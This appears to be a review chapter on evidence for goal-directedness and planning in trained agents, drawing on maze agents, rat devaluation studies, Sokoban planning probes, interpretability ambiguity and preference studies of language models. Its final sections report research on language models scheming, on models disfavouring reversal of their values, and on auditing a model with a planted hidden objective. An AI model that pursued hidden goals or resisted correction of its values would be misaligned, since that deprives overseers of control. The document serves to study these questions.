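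The network in the maze with the cheese is a better candidate for an agent that aims for a destination. A route to the top right corner may have to go down or left first, so always moving in one direction isn't enough. The network must take the layout into account, perhaps by planning or by using a learned rule for following corridors.

To decide when behaviour counts as pursuing a goal, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path, one in which the agent is trying to reach a particular square and one in which it follows a policy that needn't aim at anything. In a small grid, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's former location was goal-directed, but only 0.07 for an agent that had memorised a route and moved at random once off it. Because this method turns Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation, it supports the predictive claim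 about a goal but leaves the causal claim open. Langosco and colleagues note that goal misgeneralisation can occur without a learned optimiser and that their experiments don't demonstrate one.

Friedl and colleagues use a stricter definition that requires optimal behaviour in training, so a CoinRun agent that sometimes dies or gets stuck wouldn't qualify.

### One hundred and eight training histories

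Each agent in these experiments trained on one task, but current AI systems go through several stages of training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how a sequence of goals affects what an agent pursues afterwards.

Brown and Young's agents saw a picture of an 8-by-8 maze and had to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. They earned 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 points for every other step. Three colours and four shapes made 12 possible goals, and Brown and Young trained one agent on each. They then made eight copies of every agent and trained each copy on a second goal, one of the eight red or black objects. The main analysis used all 12 + 12 × 8 = 108 agents.

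These agents trained in mazes that contained only one object, so they never had to choose between objects. Each test maze contained two objects from a set of 24, which included some in a new colour, green, and some in two new shapes. Each of the 276 possible pairs formed one test environment, and every agent played 100 episodes in each.

Nothing in the training required the agents to choose consistently. To find out whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and supposed that

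*P*(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(score of A − score of B)).

If A scores one more than B, and B scores one more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time. Circular preferences, like those of the fruit trader's victim, wouldn't fit any set of scores. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the rest. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time. (This average leaves out near-ties. It also covers the full set of 298 agents, because they had trained another 190 with a second, worthless object in some of the mazes.)

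The scores show which features of a goal the agents had learned to pursue. Shape generally counted for more than colour. For example, an agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red things and was only mildly interested in diamonds. The cross was the strongest feature, and black, the colour of the walls, was the weakest.

Brown and Young note that earlier work found a bias towards shape in networks of this kind, which apply the same weights to every part of an image. But in the maze used by Langosco and colleagues, agents chose the yellow gem over the red line, following colour rather than shape. The objects and the training differed, and neither study tested which difference was responsible. The rule that neural networks prefer shape is therefore too general to predict what a new agent will do.

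### Predicting preferences from training

Preferences learned early in training persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, though neither was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross had a much weaker preference for crosses than one trained on a red cross alone. Reversing the order of goals that shared a feature could change the agent's final preferences considerably. When the goals had nothing in common, Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order.

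They developed a method, *latent policy gradients*, that predicts such preferences from the training history. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape in the tests. In the simplest version, an object's value *v* is the number for its colour plus the number for its shape, and the agent's chance of reaching the object when it is alone in the maze is *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^−*v*). The method simulates training by adjusting the numbers in small steps to increase

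*p* + *τh*(*p*).

Here *h*(*p*) is the entropy, which measures how random the outcome is, and *τ* determines how heavily it is weighted. The expression changes with *p* at the rate 1 − *τv*, so training stops when *v* reaches 1/*τ*. Brown and Young's fitted *τ* was about 0.7, which gives a final *v* of about 1.43 and an 81% chance of reaching the goal.

We can see how this produces the effects of history if we assume that all features start at zero, change at the same rate, and stop changing when the goal's value reaches 1. If the goal has value *v* when a stage begins, each of its two features gains (1 − *v*)/2.

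| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Blue and diamond keep their value in the second row because later training doesn't reduce it. In the third row, the red cross is already worth 0.5 when its stage begins, because it is red. The remaining 0.5 is split equally between red and the cross, so the cross ends up with 0.25 instead of 0.5. In the last row, the diamond comes second and ends up with the smaller value.

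The full method also allows agents to learn some features faster than others and allows training on one feature to affect another. It uses the same 57 settings for all the agents, and 55 of them describe these learning speeds and the effects between features. With the settings Brown and Young fitted, and starting from zero, a red cross gets about 67% of its value from its shape, while a red diamond gets only 44%, which matches the exception they had observed.

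When fitted to all 298 agents, the method correctly identified the more popular object in 87.71% of the pairs if the rates include episodes in which the agent reached neither object, and in 79.03% if the rates exclude those episodes. Both figures leave out near-ties and come from agents that Brown and Young had used for the fitting, but the average error was almost the same on agents they had held back.

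A version that considered only the last goal scored 77.28% on the more favourable measure, so earlier training clearly matters. But a version that treated both goals as a single stage, ignoring their order, scored 87.10%. Order can make a large difference to a particular agent and still explain little of the variation among all agents. Brown and Young suggest that their model may not yet fully capture the effects of order.

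Each agent was trained with only one random seed, which is a concern given McCoy and colleagues' results. An odd result for one agent may be an accident of that run. The general patterns are more reliable because they are averages over many agents with related histories.

### Coherent choices without a planner

Consistent preferences don't show that an agent is a planner with a goal, though an agent that has them and finds its way through an unfamiliar maze to the object it likes best looks a lot like one. A steel ball among magnets would show the same consistency without predicting or comparing anything. Suppose we place the ball halfway between two of 24 magnets, give it a random nudge, and record where it ends up. One number for each magnet's strength would predict the results well, and we would never find that magnet A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

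A network could work similarly, with one part responding to red, another to crosses, and the stronger response determining which way the agent moves. We would expect such a mechanism to produce values that add up across features. We would expect the same from a planner whose goal assigns points to colours and shapes, so we can't tell from the scores which of the two the agent uses.

The agents had to get around walls, which magnets can't do, but the mazes were fairly open because each cell had only a 0.2 probability of being a wall. A rule such as "move towards the object, and step sideways if there is a wall" might often have been enough. Brown and Young counted how often the agent reached each object first. This doesn't show whether it took the shortest route, or whether it would take a sensible detour if a familiar route closed.

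The tests also couldn't show whether the goals were fixed in the sense the wrapper claim requires. The agents didn't learn during the tests, so nothing they encountered could have changed their preferences. The second stage of training did change those preferences, but the wrapper claim concerns only changes that come from the agent's own thinking, and these agents may not have been capable of such thinking.

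### Teaching a trained network something new

Inductive bias helps to predict how an agent will behave, but it can also serve as evidence about what the agent has learned. Suppose two courier robots make identical deliveries, and we then train both to ring a bell in a few places, all within ten steps of the green door. A robot that already represents distances on a map may start ringing everywhere within ten steps of the door, while one with a separate habit for each junction may ring only in the places we showed it. They learn the new task differently because they start with different information.

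Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this idea into a method they call an *inductive bias probe*. They trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Kepler could also predict orbits very well, but Newton explained them with a law that applied to other problems. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether their network had learned anything like Newton's law.

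The researchers made 100 small sets of examples, each with a different quantity to predict. Every quantity was a simple function of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities that determine an orbit in Newton's theory. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the network on each set and examined its predictions for new orbits. If the original network already represented orbits as Newton did, the copies should have made similar predictions for orbits with similar masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Instead, they often made different predictions for very similar orbits and similar predictions for very different ones.

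They also fine-tuned the network to predict the force of gravity, then searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas, all nonsensical. One depended on only one of the masses and left out the distance. With a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they found the correct law every time, so the method could find the law when a model had learned it.

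In a simpler case of the probe, a walker moves along a line of five positions, and the network receives only the moves. "Right, left" and "stay, stay" both end where the walker started, so a network that keeps track of the position should treat them alike when it learns something new. Vafa and colleagues gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on a few examples, and checked whether sequences ending in the same place got the same label. On a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (perfect), five types of network scored between 0.48 and 0.78, even though all five had always predicted a legal next move.

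Experiments with the board game Othello helped to explain this. Vafa and colleagues took networks that had learned to predict moves and fine-tuned them to reconstruct the whole board. The networks often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the right one. They seemed to group positions by which moves were legal next. This fits Nayebi's point about distinctions that an agent's tasks never test, because a network that only has to predict a legal move can do so without distinguishing boards that allow the same moves.

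The probe shows which information a network relies on when it has to learn something from a few examples. This is an advantage over trying to read a world model directly from the network's internal activity, where a researcher may find the position of every piece even though the network doesn't use it. Fine-tuning results support the probe. Networks that scored better on the Othello probe also did better when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned them on other questions about the board, such as which player had more pieces.

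However, the tester has to name a world model first. A low score shows that the network doesn't generalise according to that model, but it may be using a different one that the tester didn't consider. Fine-tuning could also fail to draw on something the network uses in its original task. A high score would be evidence only of a world model, not of a fixed goal. Even so, the results show that excellent predictions are weak evidence for the general knowledge that a planner needs outside its usual tasks.

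### How far the predictions reach

The best forecasts so far are for small agents in simple mazes. To test how well their method generalises, Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one goal, then used it to predict the preferences of agents with two. Its error was 0.19, where 0 is perfect and treating all outcomes as equally likely gives 0.38. A version fitted to agents trained in mazes without worthless objects did about as well on agents trained in mazes with them. So the method can handle training somewhat more complicated than the training it was fitted to, as long as the network design, learning algorithm and type of maze stay the same.

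For language models, the evidence supports more limited predictions. McCoy and colleagues' results give us reason to expect another copy of BERT, trained the same way, to fail on passive sentences, but we couldn't use them to predict how it would do on sentences with the subject and object swapped. The results are also from 2019, and today's models are much larger and go through several kinds of training. Brown and Young hope to extend their approach to such systems but haven't yet tried. They would need to know which features to assign values to. They chose the colours and shapes in their mazes themselves, but nobody has a similar list of everything a language model might come to value.

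All these forecasts are about behaviour. To predict whether training will produce a wrapper, researchers would need a set of trained agents whose control structures they had already identified, like the 400 robots that the engineers opened up. They could then look for patterns in which kinds of training produced which structures, as Brown and Young did for preferences.

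## Evidence from changed situations and from inside the system

Psychologists had to tell goals from habits long before anyone trained a neural network to play games. A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it expects the food and wants it, or out of habit, because past rewards have strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it. The rat presses and eats in both cases, so watching it for longer doesn't show which explanation is right.

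### The rat and the lever

In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson distinguished the two possibilities with a procedure called *outcome devaluation*. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, the experimenters let it eat the pellets and make it ill, so that it stops wanting them. They return it to the lever and count its presses without giving it any food.

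If the rat pressed because it expected pellets, it should now press less. A habit contains no record of what the pressing was for, so an illness somewhere else shouldn't weaken it. Pressing less suggests that the rat represents the outcome and that this representation helps control what it does, while pressing as much as before suggests a habit.

The experimenters withhold food during the test because a rat acting from habit could otherwise learn from each unpleasant pellet to press less. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* describes rats that kept pressing while no food came. They visited the food tray less than rats whose food was still good, so they had evidently stopped wanting the food. When the food returned, pressing fell in the rats that had received only saline.

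An ill rat might also press a lever less because it is less active overall. To control for this, experimenters can use two levers that deliver pellets of different flavours and devalue only one flavour. A rat that is only less active presses both levers less, but a rat that represents the outcomes prefers the lever whose pellets it still wants.

Adams also found that rats respond to devaluation after moderate training but not after extensive training. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* reports that later experiments confirmed this. The usual explanation is that a habit gradually takes over. If so, the control structure behind the pressing changes while the pressing itself looks the same, and the result of a devaluation test may no longer hold after more training.

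The number of sessions alone doesn't determine whether rats stay sensitive to devaluation, though. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats working for alcohol still responded to devaluation after at least 100 sessions, although some had become less sensitive and others more. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, where the lever slid into the cage to signal each new trial, rats were sensitive after one session but rapidly became insensitive.

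A rat's passing the test is good evidence for a causal claim about pellets, but no evidence for a wrapper. The rat may want pellets only because it is hungry, and it may have many other wants that nothing directs from above.

### Habits that imitate planning

Outcome devaluation gives only a few informative measurements per animal. In 2011, Daw and colleagues introduced the *two-step task*, which gives hundreds per person. On each trial a person chooses A or B. Choosing A leads to state *a* 70% of the time and to state *b* otherwise, while B usually leads to *b*. In each state the person makes another choice, which may pay out. The chances of a payout drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so the person has to keep learning.

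Suppose someone chooses A, lands in *b* against the odds, and wins. A simple habit strengthens whatever choice came before the win, so it favours A. A planner raises its estimate of *b*, which B usually leads to. If that estimate rises by 10 points, A becomes worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 points more and B 7 points more, so the planner becomes more inclined to choose B.

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, used simulated agents to show that a more elaborate habit can also produce the planner's pattern. Their agent treats the last trial as a cue and learns four rules: after a win in *a*, choose A; after a loss in *a*, choose B; after a win in *b*, choose B; after a loss in *b*, choose A.

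| What happened after choosing A | Simple habit moves towards | Planner moves towards | Four-rule habit chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| reached *a*, won | A | A | A |
| reached *a*, lost | B | B | B |
| reached *b*, won | A | B | B |
| reached *b*, lost | B | A | A |

The four-rule agent never predicts where a choice will lead. Another agent tracks which state currently gives more reward and has a fixed response for each case, and it too looks very much like a planner. In a simplified version of the task, both collected more reward than a simple habit did, so a heavily trained animal would have a reason to learn such rules.

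Even a simple habit can look like planning if the experimenter analyses the data carelessly. In the simplified version, each choice leads to its usual state 80% of the time, and one state gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%. Suppose the agent makes the better choice on half the trials. The probability of reaching the usual state and getting a reward is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 after the better choice and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 after the worse one, so 80% of rewards in the usual state follow the better choice. For rewards in the unusual state, the probabilities are 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so only 20% follow the better choice.

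An agent that made the better choice probably preferred it already and will probably make it again. It therefore repeats its choice more often after usual wins than after unusual ones, as a planner would, even though it ignores which state it reached. Akam and colleagues confirmed that a previously proposed correction removes this false sign of planning. The correction doesn't reveal the four-rule habit.

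Another weakness of the original task is that planning hardly helps. In the simulations, the planner won on 55.7% of trials and the simple habit on 55.8%, compared with 50% for random choice. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also reports that planning doesn't improve accuracy in this task. In the simplified version, the planner won on 64.9% of trials and the habit on 59.4%. This matters for Ruthenis's argument from varied training because a task can be uncertain and constantly changing and still give a planner no advantage for training to reward.

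*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a later version of the task that occasionally reverses the connections, so that A usually leads to *b*. After a win in *a*, a planner that has noticed the reversal chooses B, while the four-rule habit still chooses A. The experimenters could design this change because somebody had already thought of the four-rule habit.

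### What a changed situation has to change

A useful test takes at least two control structures that fit the agent's past behaviour and finds a situation where they lead to different actions. The agent must not have trained on that situation. If experimenters made rats ill every week and let them learn from the consequences, the rats could learn the heuristic "after an illness, leave the lever alone", and reduced pressing would no longer show that they represented the pellets.

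We can check the courier robot's training situations and see that none contained a pallet. A language model is trained on so much text that testers often can't tell whether it included something like their test. A language model's good performance on a puzzle that looks new is therefore weaker evidence than an agent's good performance in a maze when the testers know exactly which mazes it was trained on.

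Testing the wrapper claim requires a broader change than spoiling one kind of food. Suppose an agent earns money to make paperclips, and money suddenly stops being useful for that. A wrapper-mind that understands this should stop earning money everywhere, including in situations where earning it had always worked. If the agent keeps earning money in some of them, it may have several goals, or heuristics that no loop can override. But it may also be a wrapper-mind that left earning money to habit and hasn't yet noticed the problem, so testers would have to give it time and a reason to reconsider.

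### Reading a plan inside a network

Researchers can also look at the mechanism inside artificial agents, and one of their clearest cases comes from the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so pushing a box into a corner may make the level impossible to solve.

In 2019, Guez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network to play Sokoban. They didn't give it a world model or a search routine, but it played like a planner and solved more levels when it had time to compute before moving. A complicated set of heuristics might have produced the same behaviour. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the network was planning or using such heuristics.

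They define an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They trained a network of the same type, which stores 32 numbers for each square of the board in each of its three layers. They then looked for the plan with *linear probes*, formulas that multiply each number by a weight and add up the results.

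One probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off a given square, and in which direction. Another predicted the agent's own movements onto the square in the same way. Each probe took 32 numbers as input and had five possible answers (four directions and "never"), so it needed only 160 weights and could hardly have solved the puzzle by itself. Probes that received the picture of the board instead did much worse, which means the network had already computed something about its future moves.

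When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions on the board, the directions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. The decoded plans became more accurate while the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps.

A plan that can be decoded may still have no effect on the agent, so researchers tested this by altering the plan. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's activations on the short route, and the weights for the direction they wanted at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level using the long route.

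| Layer altered | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights worked surprisingly often, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route can push the agent off it. But the probe weights worked far better in most cases, and Bush and colleagues give examples in which the network's whole decoded plan changed to follow the new route. These results support the claim that the network represents a plan and acts on it.

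Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined another network of this type in more detail. They read the plan directly from the stored numbers, without probes. They classed 59 of the network's 96 channels as carrying plans, where a *channel* is one of the 32 numbers in a layer, taken across the whole board. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step lowered the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the 59, to match the size of the other group, still lowered the rate by 41.3%.

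Taufeeque and colleagues also traced some of the weights that build the plan. Some extend a route one square at a time, and others turn it. A wall produces a negative value, which spreads back along the route and removes it. If a box could leave a square in two directions, the stronger signal suppresses the weaker one. When they cut the connections responsible for this suppression in one level, both routes stayed active.

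In their most striking demonstration, they got the network, which had trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, to solve a 40 by 40 level by multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4. A correlation between a few numbers and future moves alone would have given them no reason to try that change. They found similar mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random starts.

### A planner with what sort of goal?

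Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that their network is a learned optimiser that acts as an agent, and therefore that such optimisers exist. They cite its planning process and channel values that work somewhat like a score, with positive values spreading from targets and negative values from obstacles.

However, the score doesn't match the reward the network was trained on. Training subtracted 0.1 points for every step, but the values in these channels don't fall as a route gets longer. The network usually chooses the shorter of two routes because that route joins up first and then suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make the network take the longer route. An observer who saw only its usual choices would say that it wants to save steps. That claim predicts the network's behaviour on most levels, but the causal claim that the network compares the lengths of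 routes seems to be false.

The experiments changed the network's routes but not its goal of putting boxes on targets, so they did not test for a wrapper. Such a test would swap the goal, for example by making the network represent an empty square as a target and checking whether it plans for that square in every kind of level. Even a success would show only a small wrapper, like the chess engine's, because in Sokoban the network has no other abilities to direct and there are no arguments that might change its goal.

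Bush and colleagues say nobody knows whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) reports that recurrent networks did better in Sokoban than non-recurrent ones in every setting tested, which fits the idea that recurrence makes a search routine easier to learn. Recurrence isn't essential, though, since Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a non-recurrent network.

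Players who don't look ahead do badly in Sokoban, but networks can succeed at other tasks by simpler means. The CoinRun agent seemed to need only a rule about going right, and the Othello networks seemed to track little more than which moves were legal. Even the Sokoban planner tends to keep going straight unless it has to turn, and in one level its connection weights decided between two equally good routes. Taufeeque and colleagues found no clear pattern in 21 channels. A network can evidently contain both a working planner and many heuristics, so finding one doesn't rule out the other.

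### Too many explanations of one small network

Inspecting a network may not resolve the difficulty with behaviour. The network works in one particular way, but researchers still have to describe that way in terms people can understand, and several descriptions may fit.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search almost completely. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each. It computes XOR, which is "on" when exactly one of its two on-off inputs is on. XOR can be built from simpler operations in more than one way, such as "at least one input is on, and they are not both on" or "the left input is on and the right is off, or the other way round".

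The same activity in a network can fit rival descriptions. For example, a unit that adds two inputs has a value of 0 if both are off, 1 if one is on, and 2 if both are on. If we count 1 and 2 as "yes", then "yes" means that at least one input is on. If we count only 2 as "yes", it means that both are on.

Méloux and colleagues followed the two strategies that researchers commonly use. One is to find a *circuit*, a part of the network that produces the right answers by itself, and then work out what its units compute. They found 85 perfect circuits in this network, with an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

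The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for parts of the network that match its steps. You test a match by changing that part of the network and checking whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. So although causal experiments are better evidence than correlations, these didn't identify which algorithm the network used.

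As the number of units in each hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of explanations found by the circuit strategy rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may differ. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

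One reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit is reason enough to reject a quite different explanation, and simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two explanations tie for smallest and are mirror images of each other, so preferring the simplest can't decide between them.

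Even if the network implements one particular algorithm, as a realist may insist, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that identifying it still requires evidence that singles it out. Researchers can set stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls for explanations that give a continuous chain of causes from input to output. Such standards should rule out some rival explanations, though perhaps not all.

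Researchers match an algorithm to a network by translating the network's activity into the algorithm's steps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that if they may use any translation, however complicated, they learn nothing from a match, because the translation itself can do the computation they credit to the network. This is a good reason to prefer the simple probes and single channels used in the Sokoban studies, but it also means that those studies' conclusions depend on an assumption about how networks store information.

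Pragmatists reply that an explanation doesn't have to be the only correct one if it lets us predict and control the system. This is enough for only some questions about control. If every surviving explanation of a courier robot implies that a certain change will send it to the blue door, we can make the change without choosing between them. But if only some of them put a fixed goal in an outermost loop, we can't claim to have found a wrapper. The researchers then need an experiment for which those explanations predict different results, just as they did with behavioural evidence.

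### Consistent choices in language models

Language models are much harder to inspect than a Sokoban network, and most of the evidence about their goals comes from their answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They used 500 outcomes and asked each question with the options in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

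They then gave each outcome *x* an average utility *μ*ₓ and a variance *σ*ₓ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The model should choose *x* over *y* with probability

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time.

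The fit improved as models became more capable. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like that of the fruit trader's victim. If a model chose by tossing a coin for each pair, 25% would, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. The preferences also count as a real pattern on Dennett's test, because the method needs only 1,000 numbers to describe them across all 124,750 pairs of 500 outcomes.

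Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". Their evidence clearly supports the descriptive claim. It also supports the predictive claim for this kind of question and, to some extent, for others. When asked open questions, such as which museum painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

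For the causal claim, they trained linear probes to estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. In the largest models, the probes did this nearly as well as the fitted utilities. This shows that the model's activity contains the information. The Sokoban researchers had similar evidence, but they had to alter the plans to show that the network used what they had decoded. Someone could test a language model in the same way by changing the activity that represents an outcome's utility and checking whether the model's choices change in conversation and practical tasks as well as in the questionnaire.

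One of the paper's own results makes a single controlling utility function less likely. The fitted utilities implied that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly. Its choices and its denial are both answers to questions, and a goal that directed all of its behaviour would have to account for both. It is therefore not enough for a defender to say that the choices show the model's real values and the denial is only talk.

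The study also bears on whether goals stay fixed. Larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their present preferences had reversed, especially when those preferences were strong. Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models resist having their values changed. Disliking a change is also different from having a goal that learning and reflection can't alter. Many people would dislike the thought of losing their convictions but later lose them anyway.

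### Inconsistent mistakes

If a model did have a fixed wrong goal, we might expect its failures to point in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured whether they do. They gave the same model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average result is from the target, and variance is how much the results scatter around their average. Suppose a robot is meant to leave a parcel at a door but always leaves it 3 metres to the right. Its bias² is 9 and its variance is 0. A second robot leaves the parcel 3 metres to the left half the time and 3 metres to the right the other half. Its average is exactly at the door, so its bias² is 0 and its variance is 9. Hägele and colleagues call the variance's share of the error *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the first robot and 1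 for the second.

Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was also true when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so the pattern isn't explained just by harder questions taking longer. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

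Model size had mixed effects on coherence. In one family of models, larger versions were more coherent on easy questions, but about the same or less coherent on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, as though they learned the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

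They conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a stable wrong goal. This bears on the predictive claim because, for the models and tasks they tested, assuming a fixed wrong goal would be a poor way to predict many of the mistakes.

A reliable agent can have very incoherent errors. Suppose a model passes a test 99 times out of 100. If we score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, the bias² is 0.01² = 0.0001 and the variance is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, so 99% of the error comes from variance. This share is the error-incoherence. With a single pass-or-fail test it always equals the success rate, so it is only 1% for a model that passes once in 100 attempts. We therefore can't infer from incoherent errors that the models' behaviour as a whole is erratic, or that nothing in them aims at passing.

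The measure also doesn't settle the causal claim, because a wrapper-mind with an unreliable planner would make scattered mistakes, and an agent with no goal could make the same mistake every time. Besides, the tasks had agreed right answers, and Hägele and colleagues didn't think training had aimed at the wrong target in these tasks. They worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve in cases where training does aim at the wrong target, which are the cases that people who fear a fixed wrong goal have in mind.

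Hägele and colleagues give a more general reason to doubt that large models will become optimisers. They argue that, of all the ways a system can change from moment to moment, only a tiny fraction optimise a fixed objective. This counting argument has the same weakness as the others.

### What the chimpanzee studies got wrong

Some researchers have reported that language models scheme, meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Carlsmith uses the word more narrowly. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs, and once signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Many scientists thought that conversation with apes was close.

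The psychologist Herb Terrace then filmed his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs Nim made. The videos showed trainers unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped for. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs and mostly repeated his demand for an orange. He might have learned only that making many signs brought him food. Earlier researchers had collected impressive anecdotes without seriously testing simple explanations like this one.

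Summerfield and colleagues argue that work on scheming has similar faults. They say it relies on striking examples, uses too few control conditions, and does not clearly state what would count against the claim that a model is scheming. In their account, a scheming model would need goals that differ from what people want, a tendency to pursue them without being told to, and some knowledge of the difference. It would also need the ability to succeed, which is separate from the tendency to try.

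In many experiments, researchers give the model a goal, sometimes telling it that nothing else matters, and then introduce a conflict. The model's response may show that it can act on a goal against other considerations. It doesn't show that training gave the model that goal, because a model that follows the most prominent instruction could act the same way. A control condition with a weaker instruction, or none, would help to separate these explanations.

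Researchers also quote the reasoning that models write before they answer, as if it showed the mechanism directly. Summerfield and colleagues cite experiments in which a hint often changed a model's answer, but the written reasoning mentioned relying on the hint only 20 to 30% of the time. Written reasoning can help us predict what a model will do, but to show that it caused an action, a researcher would have to change the reasoning and see whether the action changes.

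Summerfield and colleagues criticise other people's evidence, so their paper neither establishes nor refutes any of the three claims about models. They say they want better methods because the risk may be real. By their standards, the experiments they review support descriptions of what models did in particular set-ups, and perhaps some predictions about similar ones. A causal claim about a model's own lasting goal would need more evidence.

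Researchers can get a proper control by studying a model whose objective they already know. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues planted an objective in a language model for auditors to look for. The auditors' answer can be checked against the planted objective, whereas nobody could check a claim about what the chimpanzee Washoe meant by her signs.

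An auditor who names the planted objective has learned something about the content of the model's goals and can use it to predict what the model will do in new situations. To support a causal claim, the auditor would also have to find what represents the objective inside the model and show that changing it changes the behaviour. The researchers' knowledge of what they planted can't replace that step, because training might have produced either a planner that aims at the objective or a large set of heuristics that serve it.
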